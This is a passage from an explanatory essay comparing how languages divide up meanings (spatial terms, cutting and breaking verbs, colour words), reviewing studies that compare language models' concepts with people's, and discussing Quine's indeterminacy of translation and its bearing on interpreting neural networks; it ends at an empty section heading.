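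The map of all nine languages still showed some order, but the strongest shared tendencies did not match the English prepositions. Drawings of attachment formed a loose cluster, as did drawings of things inside containers. Small objects resting on something were close to objects hovering over it, although English separates "on" from "over". A man on a roof and a book on a shelf lay some distance from that group, although English uses "on" for them too.

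A later study, *"Natural concepts" revisited in the spatial-topological domain*, asked speakers of seven languages for the best example of each spatial term and found substantial agreement within and across languages. Spatial words, like colour words, may share their best examples across languages while differing in their boundaries. But the seven languages were Dutch, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Spanish, all written languages with many speakers, so the study is open to the complaint that critics made about Berlin and Kay's sample.

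Majid and colleagues moved from places to events. Their 61 film clips showed people slicing carrots, smashing plates, tearing cloth, snapping twigs and so on, and 24 researchers collected descriptions in 28 languages, from three speakers per language on average. Yélî Dnye speakers managed with three verbs for the whole set, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, used more than fifty. Despite this, a few dimensions captured much of how the languages grouped the clips:

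- The most important was how predictable the place of the break is. A knife cuts a carrot where someone puts the blade, but a plate hit with a hammer may break anywhere.
- Tearing cloth by hand stood apart from everything else, and many languages have a verb for it alone.
- Among the unpredictable breaks, some languages separate snapping a stick from smashing a pot.

Majid and colleagues compared each language's pattern with the overall one to check that this wasn't just an effect of averaging. The average correlations were 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62 for the three dimensions, so the shared pattern describes most of the languages fairly well.

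### Same words, different boundaries

Related words in two languages don't necessarily express the same concept, even when one language borrowed the word from the other. Sranan, a creole language of Suriname, took its verbs *koti* and *broko* from English "cut" and "break". But Sranan speakers use *koti* for breaking a thread with the hands, because the thread parts cleanly, whereas English speakers say "break" because nobody used a blade. A dictionary that glossed *koti* simply as "cut" would miss this difference. Dutch *breken* has the same origin as "break", but it covers snapping a stick and not smashing a pot.

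Differences in naming also don't establish that speakers have different concepts. In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese to name a set of household containers, such as bottles and jars, and to judge how similar the containers were. The three groups divided the containers among their words in clearly different ways, but their judgements of similarity were much alike.

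Names and other judgements are not fully independent, though. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has some colour boundaries where English has none. Kay and Regier cite memory experiments in which Berinmo speakers distinguished colours better when a Berinmo boundary ran between them, but not when an English boundary did. English speakers showed the reverse. Both groups may have remembered the names as well as the colours, in which case the results are weaker evidence of how the colours looked to them.

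Naming and similarity judgements both help show whether a model's "bottle" tracks the human concept. Naming shows where the word stops applying, while similarity judgements show something about the knowledge behind it. Malt's result implies that this knowledge can be nearly the same in two people whose words have different boundaries.

### Who chooses the dimensions?

The main objection to the method, which Levinson and Meira credit to the anthropologist John Lucy, is that investigators tend to build the distinctions of their own language into the stimuli. Speakers can sort only the drawings they are shown, so if those drawings differ in the ways that matter for "in" and "on", the results will look like variations on "in" and "on".

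Colour chips are the best example of how stimuli can miss part of a word's meaning. Some researchers have interpreted colour words in Hanunóo, in the Philippines, and Zuni, in New Mexico, as partly about dryness and freshness. A chip is neither fresh nor dry, but a speaker can still name it, and the linguist will record only the colour, with no sign that part of the meaning is missing.

Levinson and Meira reply that teams of fieldworkers with long experience of different languages can reduce the danger by trying several versions of the stimuli, and that the method is sounder than the alternatives. Majid and colleagues took more specific precautions. They looked for distinctions in earlier work on unrelated languages and in children's mistakes, such as an English-speaking child's use of "open" for breaking a leg off a doll. They also filmed events outside the supposed domain, such as opening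 a book and peeling a banana, in case speakers grouped these with cutting and breaking, but speakers mostly didn't.

The reply is convincing for distinctions that a drawing or film can show. Speakers sometimes give answers outside the intended categories. When shown a drawing of a goldfish in a bowl, some Tiriyó speakers said where the fish was relative to the bowl, and others used the word for being in water. Speakers of Yucatec Maya described about a third of the drawings without a spatial expression of the kind under study. The theory that Levinson and Meira were testing also did not predict the "attachment" cluster. But a linguist could not discover freshness this way, because it is absent from every chip, and would need to hear how people use the words outside the experiment. The researchers in the cutting and breaking project did know much more about their languages than the clips could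 show.

The same difficulty is worse with a model. An investigator who compares its colour words with people's on 330 chips learns only about hue and lightness. The investigator also lacks years of daily contact with the model's ordinary usage, so somebody would have to collect examples of that usage.

### How researchers compare similarity structures

Suppose people and a model each rate how similar pairs of things are, from 0 to 10. The ratings below are invented.

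| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 8 | 6 |
| dog and cat | 6 | 8 |
| wolf and cat | 5 | 5 |
| dog and hammer | 1 | 1 |
| wolf and hammer | 0 | 0 |
| cat and hammer | 1 | 1 |

The researcher treats each column as a list of numbers and computes the correlation between them:

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √( Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² · Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² )

Here *p* and *m* are the ratings by people and by the model, and *p̄* and *m̄* are their averages, both 3.5. The numerator is 49.5 and the denominator is 53.5, so *r* is about 0.93. The comparison uses only the pattern of similarities, so it needs no assumption about how the model represents dogs and wolves, and a researcher can apply it to ratings, names or activations.

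People put the dog closest to the wolf and this model puts it closest to the cat, yet the correlation between them is 0.93. It is that high because of the three pairs that include the hammer, which anyone who knows anything about animals and tools will get right. Without those pairs, the correlation drops to 0.14. A high correlation thus depends partly on how many easy contrasts the researcher included.

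It also does not determine the boundaries of word meanings, as the container study shows for people. Changing the labels while keeping all the distances the same would not change the correlation.

### Which object is the odd one out?

Different raters use a scale from 0 to 10 differently, so many studies ask people to make a choice instead. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the start of the best-known collection of such choices. People see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two, so a tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The collection, part of the THINGS project, grew to 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according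 to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

A network need not understand the question to take this test. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), the researchers took the activation *z* for each image from the network's second-last layer, with negative values set to zero, and computed

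similarity of *i* and *j* = *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ

for the three possible pairs. The pair with the largest product counts as the most similar, and the object left over is the network's choice. This makes it possible to compare a model's internal states with human choices, without the worry that the model has misread the instructions.

People do not always agree on the odd one out. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the agreement between people to estimate a ceiling of about 68% for predicting their choices, compared with 33% for guessing. The object representations it derived from language models stayed below that ceiling. Part of the shortfall may come from the stimuli, because people judged photographs and the representations came from language. A photograph shows one particular dog, and its colour or pose can affect the choice.

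More demanding tests check whether the similarities stay the same when the task changes. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities between concepts from feature lists, choices among three items, and direct ratings of pairs. The table shows how much of the variance in human similarities the model's similarities explained.

| Source of the model's similarities | Human feature lists | Human choices among three | Human ratings of pairs |
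|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices among three | 82% | 80% | 69% |

The paper concludes, as its title indicates, that people's similarities are consistent across tasks and the model's are not, although any one of these figures could support a headline about human-like concepts. If a model's similarities depend on the task, then a correlation reflects the task as well as the concept, and there may be no single structure behind the word. The model dates from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may well be more consistent, but a researcher who uses only one task can't tell whether they are.

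*From Tokens to Thoughts*, a more recent comparison, found something close to the dog and wolf problem in real data. Language models' category boundaries broadly matched people's, but the models did less well on fine distinctions of meaning. Encoder models, which process a text but aren't built to continue it, matched human categories better than much larger models of the kind used in chatbots, so size alone evidently doesn't bring a model's categories closer to people's.

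### Do models know how things feel?

The wolf example concerned relations between concepts. Researchers can also compare the content of each concept by asking people and models to rate words on scales, such as how strongly a thing involves touch or how pleasant it is. According to a summary by Chlapanis and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings with two large collections of human ratings, the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. The models agreed strongly with people on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do.

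*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) had reported a similar division. Language alone seemed enough to capture emotion, a word's salience and how easily people can picture a thing, but it captured less well what people know through their senses and bodies. The paper also suggests that a model may not need full sensory access, since partial access might cover much of human experience. This is harder to judge because adding images to training did not reliably close the gap, and the paper found no simple relation between how much sensory input a model gets and how closely its ratings match people's.

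In *The Grounding Gap*, models rarely mentioned emotions when listing properties. This is compatible with the emotion result here, because those models had to generate the properties themselves, whereas here the question names emotion.

Good ratings would not show that a model has perceived anything, because it could match human colour similarities before it had processed an image. Chlapanis and colleagues also cite work from 2021 in which researchers recovered some of the perceptual structure of colour from models trained on text alone. People write about orange as a colour between red and yellow often enough for a model to learn the arrangement.

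### Colour words from models

Colour is the domain where a test on models can come closest to the fieldworkers' design, because the human data already exist. It also comes with a theory of why colour vocabularies look as they do. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, treat a vocabulary as a compromise between simplicity and precision. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that a speaker's words carry about the colour in the speaker's mind. If there were eight equally common colours, a language with one word for all of them would have a complexity of 0 bits, one with two words for four colours each would have 1 bit, and one with a word for every colour would have 3 bits. Accuracy measures how well a listener can work out the intended colour from the word. An efficient vocabulary minimises

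complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much a gain in accuracy is worth. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies come close to the minimum, and that differences in β alone produce artificial vocabularies resembling those of different languages. This would explain how languages can have very different numbers of colour words and still divide the colours in related ways.

Developers don't train language models to minimise this quantity. *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested whether models nevertheless tend towards such vocabularies, using Google's Gemini 2.0 and Meta's Llama 3.3. In an English colour-naming study, Gemini's answers closely matched those of native speakers, but it could have been repeating its training data, which included an enormous amount of English.

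The other experiment was a better test because it started from invented colour words with random meanings. The model had to learn the words from examples in its prompt, and its own use of them became the examples for the next round, much as children learn a language from the previous generation. *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, another version of the study, reports that the systems became more efficient over the rounds, as they do with human learners. Only Gemini 2.0 produced the wide range of near-optimal systems that people do, from simple to complex. The other models ended up with simple ones.

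Random systems don't occur in training data, so the models cannot have copied the answers directly, but they might still have drifted towards groupings learned from English and other languages. Gemini reached a range of systems, which counts somewhat against this, since a model that kept reverting to English groupings would produce roughly the same system each time. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, and only the best of the models tested behaved like people, so newer ones may do better.

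Efficient categories need not resemble human ones, however. *From Tokens to Thoughts* reports that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, and lose some nuance as a result. A model can be closer to the theoretical optimum than people are and, for that reason, draw its distinctions in different places. To test whether a model's colour words match ours, researchers should compare the names that it and people give to the same colour chips, and treat the efficiency score as a separate finding.

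Models that accept images can name colours directly. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested such models without giving them a list of colour words to choose from. One experiment compared four sizes of the InternVL model, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with the same image-processing component. The models still differed noticeably in how often they used common colour words and in which ones they preferred. This resembles the result with the containers, since the words changed with the language component while the visual information stayed the same. A researcher who saw only the names might have attributed the differences to the image component.

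### One model, several languages

Most large models use many languages, so a researcher can also make the comparison within a single model. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with the internal states of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They took English descriptions of concepts such as "author" from several formal vocabularies about academic conferences and machine-translated them into French and Chinese. They recorded which sparse autoencoder features became active for each version. Then they kept only the features that the English version shared with the translation and averaged their strengths, on the theory that features active in both languages belong to the concept.

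Experts had already matched concepts across the different vocabularies, for example one vocabulary's "author" with another's. With short English descriptions alone, the similarity of the features correlated only 0.09 with these matches. The correlation rose to 0.39 after averaging with French and 0.33 after averaging with Chinese. With longer descriptions, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about Chinese, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general improvement.

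The surviving features are hard to interpret. For one "author" concept, three features remained after averaging the English and Chinese versions. Their automatic labels describe attention to the token "Sant", to numerical outputs and to the token "N", none of which is obviously related to authors. The labels may be wrong, as many automatic labels are. Or the features may respond to something else the versions share, such as the stiff wording of the descriptions, with their repeated statements that one thing is a subclass of another.

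O'Reilly and colleagues also relied on translation, which typologists use pictures to avoid, and some of the French was barely grammatical. Showing the cutting and breaking clips to a model that accepts video, and asking it to describe them in each language, would be closer to the fieldwork. Dutch would be a good language to start with. If the model describes the smashed flower pot with *breken*, where Dutch speakers would choose another verb, it is probably using a Dutch word with an English meaning, which no test in English could reveal.

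## The argument that meaning is indeterminate, and how far it reaches in practice

Typologists count two speakers as agreeing when both give the same names to the same pictures. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that speakers could agree on every picture, and on every question a linguist might ask, without this settling what their words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who must translate the language of a people no outsider has met. The linguist has no interpreter and no related language to start from, and can observe only what reaches the speaker's senses and how the speaker behaves. Quine calls this radical translation.

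### From "Gavagai" to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess about the whole utterance. The linguist cannot learn much more by waiting for further remarks. Suppose that three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist's notes never show two of them fitting the same scene. The linguist can learn that the sentence for "Animal" also fits every scene with a rabbit only by asking the speaker.

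That requires recognising a yes and a no. Suppose the usual replies are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back, and the more common reply is probably yes, since people tend to agree with what they have just said. The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word, and the one the speaker takes more calmly is probably yes. Both methods are fallible, and Quine expects the linguist to start again if later work goes badly.

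The linguist must also check that the rabbit caused the answer. Asked whether somebody is away tracking a giraffe, a speaker may say yes all day, whatever happens to be in view. So the linguist asks the question, presents something, and asks again. If the verdict changes, what the linguist presented prompted the change. Quine uses this test to define the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of sets:

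- all the stimulations that would change the speaker's verdict from no to yes
- all the stimulations that would change it from yes to no

A stimulation here is what reaches the senses, such as a pattern of light at the eye over a few seconds. Quine defines stimulus meaning by stimulations rather than by rabbits, because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

With these methods, linguists can translate "Gavagai" as a sentence, with no more than the usual uncertainty of generalising from samples. They can also identify the word for "not", because adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and vice versa. A word that joins two sentences means "and" if speakers accept the combined sentence exactly when they accept both parts.

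To translate everything else, the linguist needs what Quine calls analytical hypotheses. The linguist divides utterances into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and matches them with English words and constructions, including plurals, articles and "is the same as". Once "gavagai" is treated as a word, it could apply to rabbits, rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or undetached rabbit parts. It could also name the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or the property of being a rabbit. Pointing cannot separate these candidates, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it, a part of it, and so on.

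Quine thinks a linguist can't settle what "gavagai" means by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the linguist must first have translated "is the same as", and a second linguist could translate that phrase differently too.

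| The linguist points to | Question in the first translation | Question in the second translation | Speaker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ear and foot of one rabbit | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Is this rabbit part from the same rabbit as that one? | Yes |
| The ears of two rabbits | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Is this rabbit part from the same rabbit as that one? | No |

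Both translations fit both answers. Quine holds that similar adjustments elsewhere could keep both dictionaries consistent with everything speakers say or would say. He admits he cannot produce two complete dictionaries of this kind, because the second would take as much work as the first.

Without that example, the argument is incomplete. Dolan (1967) argued that the indeterminacy doctrine doesn't follow from the analysis Quine offered for it. Quine points out that linguists can translate few sentences directly from observed situations, too few to determine the dictionary. But those sentences are only part of the evidence, and Quine needs a further argument to show that all of a speaker's dispositions, including those involving complicated sentences, would also leave the choice of dictionary open.

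### Three different claims

Three claims that differ greatly in strength are easy to confuse. The weakest, ordinary underdetermination, is that a limited set of data fits more than one hypothesis. For example, the first answers about Pirahã *hói* fitted both "one" and "few".

Inscrutability of reference is the stronger claim that no evidence can settle which objects a word refers to, even if the linguist has translated every sentence correctly as a whole. The dispute over rabbits and rabbit parts is an example, since "A rabbit is there" and "An undetached rabbit part is there" are true in the same situations.

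Indeterminacy of translation concerns whole sentences. Quine claims that two translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still translate the same sentence in incompatible ways. The translations could even have opposite truth values, as long as nothing a speaker might observe would prompt assent to either. This could not happen with "Gavagai", which is closely tied to what speakers see. It is more plausible for a sentence like "Neutrinos lack mass", which is connected to observation through a whole theory.

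Quine later argued for this claim by supposing that two different theories, A and B, have the same observable consequences. Two translators believe A, and both have matched the speakers' observation sentences with their own. One attributes A to the speakers and the other attributes B, although neither translator would consider believing B. Nothing the speakers say about observable events counts against either choice.

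The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only if correct translation requires nothing more than matching observation sentences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kirk argues that anyone who assumes this has already accepted indeterminacy, so the two theories add nothing. The objection seems right. Of the three claims, the one about whole sentences would trouble a linguist most, but it has the least support, and nobody has produced a realistic pair of rival translation manuals.

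### Swapping every object at once

Proxy functions provide a mechanical way to generate rival interpretations of what words refer to. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls this Quine's favourite argument for the inscrutability of reference. A proxy function *f* assigns an object to every object, and never assigns the same one to two different objects. In the rival interpretation, a name that referred to *x* refers to *f*(*x*) instead, and each predicate applies to *f* of the things it used to apply to.

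Reynolds borrows an example from Kirk in which *f* maps London to Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London. Suppose these are the only objects and only London is foggy.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Interpretation after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | applies to London | applies to Everest |
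| "is a mountain" | applies to Everest | applies to the Moon |
| "is farther from Paris than" | Everest–London, Moon–London, Moon–Everest | Moon–Everest, London–Everest, London–Moon |

"London is foggy" is true in the ordinary interpretation. After the swap, "London" refers to Everest and "is foggy" applies to Everest, so the sentence is still true. "Everest is foggy" is false in the ordinary interpretation and stays false after the swap, because "Everest" then refers to the Moon, and "is foggy" does not apply to the Moon. "The Moon is farther from Paris than Everest" stays true, because after the swap it relates London to the Moon, and that pair is on the new list.

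The pattern is general. If *a* is the object that a name referred to and *F* is the set of things a predicate applied to, then

*f*(*a*) is in *f*(*F*) exactly when *a* is in *F*

because *f* never sends two objects to the same place. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences keep their truth values as well. So do sentences with "something" and "everything", because each object that satisfied the old predicate has exactly one counterpart that satisfies the new one. "Something is both foggy and a mountain" is false before the swap and after it.

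Reynolds objects that equal truth values are not enough by Quine's own standard, which also requires that the same stimulations prompt assent. In the new interpretation, "London is foggy" says that Everest is what *f* assigns to some foggy thing. Someone with convincing evidence that Everest had never existed would reject this but still accept that London is foggy. A defender of Quine could redefine *f* so that it maps London to Everest if Everest exists, and otherwise maps London to itself. Reynolds thinks that even if this repair worked, the new version would permit extra inferences, such as that *f* assigns something to London. Quine counts such logical connections as evidence for translation, so the two versions are not equally good.

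Reynolds concedes that the mismatch shows only that Quine hasn't shown the new scheme of reference to be as good as the old one, not that the new scheme is wrong. The example does establish the more modest and hard-to-dispute point that a complete list of true sentences does not determine what their words refer to.

Many philosophers would add that "London" cannot refer to Everest because people learned the word through contact with London. Robert Williams's *Gavagai again* (2007) points out that this reply doesn't help with the rabbit example, because anyone in causal contact with a rabbit is normally also in contact with its stages and parts.

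### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

In 1975 Gareth Evans argued that a translation of "gavagai" must also explain how the word combines with others, and that many rivals fail this test. Suppose that "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. What does "white" then apply to in "white rabbit"? Williams sets out three options that Evans considered:

- If "white" applies only to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot counts as a white rabbit, because the foot is a white rabbit part.
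- If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, "white house" comes out wrong.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, "white house" is fine, but the toes of the brown rabbit's white foot are parts of a white thing, so the brown rabbit counts as white again.

A linguist could test this in the field by showing a consultant a brown rabbit with a white foot and asking whether it is a white gavagai. If the consultant says no, the first and third options fail. A question about a white house could rule out the second.

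Williams shows that Quine's defenders can answer with a more complicated rule. When people are talking about rabbits, "white" applies to a part if the whole rabbit it belongs to has a white surface. When they are talking about ears, it applies to a part if the whole ear has a white surface. The rule gives the right result for the brown rabbit, but it makes the extension of almost every adjective depend on the topic of conversation.

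Jerry Fodor's version of the objection is harder to answer. A piece of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear, so if both words apply to parts, then "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true, but ordinary speakers would reject it. The defender can again let the words depend on context, but would then have to explain why the context can't change between "rabbit" and "ear". Williams finds no good explanation and treats the sentence as a serious problem for the theory that "rabbit" applies to parts.

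The interpretation on which the word refers to rabbit stages is much more defensible. Evans had doubted that it could account for tense, since a stage lasts only an instant and so cannot have been running a minute ago. Williams replies that a present stage "was running" if an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. Similarly, a hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains endlessly many stages, but speakers might count stages of the same rabbit as one. Williams concludes that there is a strong case that the rabbit and rabbit-stage interpretations are equally well supported.

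Evans also argued that a theory of meaning should be simple, and that it should take words to apply to things whose boundaries speakers notice. Nobody notices where one rabbit stage ends and the next begins. Quine had considered a similar rule, by which linguists prefer to translate a short expression as "rabbit" and a long one as "rabbit part". He called this rule "all very well" as long as nobody mistakes it for a law about how people speak. So Evans can explain why a linguist should prefer the translation "rabbit", but Quine can still ask what fact about the speakers this preference reflects.

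### Is translation worse off than physics?

Noam Chomsky agreed that the evidence leaves translation open, but replied that every science goes beyond its data, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation is underdetermined in a second way. Once physicists have chosen a theory, the facts about nature are fixed for anyone who accepts it. But even if "the whole truth about nature" were settled, two dictionaries could fit it equally well, and no further fact would make one of them correct.

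This answer depends on which facts count as relevant. Quine allows the linguist to use only the speakers' dispositions to speak and respond, and considers it inappropriate to look deep into their heads. Linguists who study what is in the head can therefore reply that they have more facts to work with. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* describes the objection Quine's side then makes, that linguistics relies on the very "meanings" in question.

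Quine granted that a bilingual's nerves might link each sentence with its translation, but replied that a second bilingual could speak both languages in exactly the same way and have different links. This reply allows for a physical difference between the two bilinguals, and Chomsky could say that it is a difference in what they mean. Quine could still insist that it shows only how each of them would translate. The disagreement is relevant to neural networks because researchers can record their internal states.

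### Charity and natural properties

Donald Davidson, Quine's student, thought that an interpreter must assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. Without this assumption, called the principle of charity, one could give a sentence any meaning by attributing a strange enough belief to the speaker. Quine accepted a version of the principle. If a dictionary's translation implied that a whole community firmly believed "All rabbits are men reincarnate", Quine would keep that translation only if avoiding it made the dictionary much more complicated.

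Charity rules out many bad translations, but it does not settle which is correct among interpretations that make speakers equally right. The swap of London and Everest leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged, so charity cannot be used to choose between the two interpretations. Davidson himself accepted that several interpretations would remain, and he argued for the inscrutability of reference in a 1979 paper.

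David Lewis therefore added a constraint on what words refer to. Some properties, such as being a rabbit or having a certain mass, mark real similarities between things, while others group unrelated things together. Lewis called the first kind more natural, and held that if two interpretations fit a speaker's usage equally well, the one with the more natural properties is correct. This counts strongly against proxy functions, which would make "is foggy" apply to whatever *f* links to foggy things.

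Quine can answer that this again treats a linguist's preference as a fact about the speaker. Lewis would deny that it is merely a preference, because he thinks naturalness partly determines what a word refers to. No observation of speakers could decide between the two views. Even if Lewis is right, his constraint doesn't clearly separate rabbits from rabbit stages, since the stages of a rabbit also resemble one another closely.

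Other critics think the argument must contain a mistake because it also applies to speakers of our own language. If nothing settles what "gavagai" refers to, nothing settles what an English speaker's "rabbit" refers to either, and even the speaker doesn't know. Quine accepted that the argument applies to a compatriot's words, and noted that translating each English word as the same English word works well in practice. The objection shows that the conclusion is hard to accept, but it does not identify a false step in the argument.

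### Learning a word from infinitely many candidates

Psychologists often cite "gavagai" for a different worry, that a child who hears a new word faces infinitely many possible meanings and so could never learn it. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, examined this worry mathematically. They doubt that Quine was making this point, because he never says the number of possible meanings is infinite.

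Blythe and colleagues model an ideal learner who hears a word repeatedly. Each time, a set of possible meanings comes to mind, and the learner keeps only those that have come to mind every time so far. The word is learned when one meaning is left. They assume that the true meaning comes to mind every time and that every other meaning has some chance of not coming to mind.

Let *a*ₘ be the probability that the *m*th rival comes to mind on any one occasion. If the rivals are independent, the chance that this rival has survived *t* occasions is *a*ₘ multiplied by itself *t* times, or *a*ₘᵗ. The chance that the learner has eliminated all of them is

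(1 − *a*₁ᵗ) × (1 − *a*₂ᵗ) × (1 − *a*₃ᵗ) × …

Every learner will succeed in a finite time if and only if the sum

*a*₁ᵗ + *a*₂ᵗ + *a*₃ᵗ + …

approaches zero as *t* grows. With a finite number of rivals, it always does. With infinitely many, the rivals must also become less plausible quickly enough as one goes down the list. (If they are not independent, the same condition applies to the chance that each rival survives after all the rivals above it have gone.)

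The decline in plausibility can be very slow and still be quick enough. Blythe and colleagues tried *a*ₘ = 0.99/*m*⁰·⁰¹, which means that the first rival comes to mind 99% of the time and the millionth about 86% of the time. With 16.8 million rivals, some 14 million come to mind on an average occasion, but the paper's formula implies that 999 learners in 1,000 would know the word after about 690 occasions. The total number of rivals hardly affects this, because the learner is mostly waiting for an occasion when the most plausible rival doesn't come to mind. If plausibility declines even more slowly, with the logarithm of *m*, learning can fail, but only with more than about 10¹⁸ rivals. A learner who counts how often each meaning comes to mind can succeed even if the true one usually doesn't, as long as it comes to mind more often than any rival.

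So an infinite number of candidates does not make learning impossible. But the result does not cover a rival that comes to mind whenever the true meaning does. Its probability is 1, and 1ᵗ is 1 however many occasions there are, so the sum can never approach zero. "Undetached rabbit part" is such a rival for a learner who considers every meaning that fits the scene. Blythe and colleagues accept this and suggest that learners still settle on "rabbit" because they find it more plausible.

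They also suggest that odd meanings may be harmless because a learner thinks of "undetached rabbit part" only if they think of "rabbit". The odd meaning is harmless if the word means "white", because a learner who sees it used for a white cup will rule out both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". But if the word means "rabbit", no use of it will rule out either meaning.

A learner might not think of rabbit parts on some occasions. The model's learner would then drop that meaning, although nothing in the scene counted against it. A learner who always thought of parts but only sometimes of whole rabbits would reach the opposite answer from the same scenes. Speakers can agree in such cases because they share a tendency to notice certain things, and the mathematics shows that this tendency can be slight.

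### What further elicitation can settle

If two candidate meanings differ on whether a word applies in a situation that a linguist can describe or stage, more elicitation can decide between them. For example, a linguist can find out whether *kurdubu* means "wallaroo" or "male wallaroo" by asking speakers whether it applies to a female. Similarly, the examples of the white-footed rabbit and the rabbit's ear are evidence against the simplest theories about parts. Elicitation can also work for abstract words, as speakers' judgements about Koryak *ivək* showed.

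Quine counts some differences between languages as objective. For example, certain islanders reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept for any half-brother or any pelican, and English has no such sentence. A linguist can discover this without any hypothesis about how to divide the sentence into words. Quine also gives the example of comparing colour words, so his argument doesn't undermine the typologists' findings about which stimuli share a name.

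Asking more questions will not settle whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage" if Williams is right that both theories predict the same answers outside very unusual contexts. Nor will it rule out a well-designed proxy function, if there is one. The linguist has to assume that speakers find it more natural to have a word for whole, lasting animals. That is a reasonable assumption about people, who have to catch rabbits, feed them and recognise them the next day, but it does not come from the fieldwork.

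Sentences about theories, gods or neutrinos fall in between. Further questions narrow the choice of translation, but the linguist relies more heavily on guesses about how the speakers' beliefs fit together. In later remarks quoted in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine said he was attacking the uncritical idea that a sentence and its translation share a thing called a meaning. He did not conclude that translators should give up. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and thinks the degree is probably not very high. Fieldwork supports this view for words that speakers apply to things they can see and handle, because the rival translations that survive careful questioning rarely lead a linguist to expect a different answer from the next consultant.

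## Indeterminacy inside a network: when several interpretations fit the same model

Quine allowed his linguist only the evidence of what speakers say and do. In 1974 David Lewis removed that limit. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means, and asked how to work these out from the physical facts. Lewis admitted that this wasn't a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a brain.

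Researchers have access to nearly all the computational facts about a language model: its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore recasts interpretability as Lewis's project of working out a person's beliefs and desires from the physical facts, with computational facts in their place. The goal is a "thought log", a running list of what the system takes to be true and what it is trying to achieve. A list of active features would not be enough, because the features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents an instruction to kill humans or one not to.

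This is much more evidence than Quine's linguist had. Two models that always give the same answers may reach them by different routes, and researchers can look for the difference. But they still need a rule that connects the numbers to meanings. Chalmers describes two kinds of rule that philosophers have proposed:

- Under an information rule, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. A neuron that fires when an edge is in view represents edges.
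- Under a use rule, a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. If strengthening a state makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the state represents cats.

Researchers can assign a meaning to an activation by the information it carries, which they test with probes, or by how the network uses it, which they test with interventions. One study of a network that plays the board game Othello did both. A probe read from the activations whether a black tile was on a given square, and when the researchers changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The two criteria can also disagree, as with the features in GPT-2 small that responded almost only to one name but had little influence on the answer. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither criterion is sufficient alone. Information works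 well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like addition or democracy. Use works better for those ideas but often leaves several meanings open.

Many philosophers also think that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves like water. A person there could match an English speaker in every internal respect and still mean the other chemical by "water". If that is right, we can't determine what a model's "water" refers to from its internals alone. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

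Access to the model's internals would not rule out the swap of London and Everest either. Anyone who reinterprets the model's word "London" can reinterpret the internal state behind it in the same way, and every prediction about the model stays the same. Reference therefore remains inscrutable. Access to internals should help more with ordinary underdetermination, but even there interpretability researchers keep finding rival interpretations that pass the same tests.

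### The same function in other coordinates

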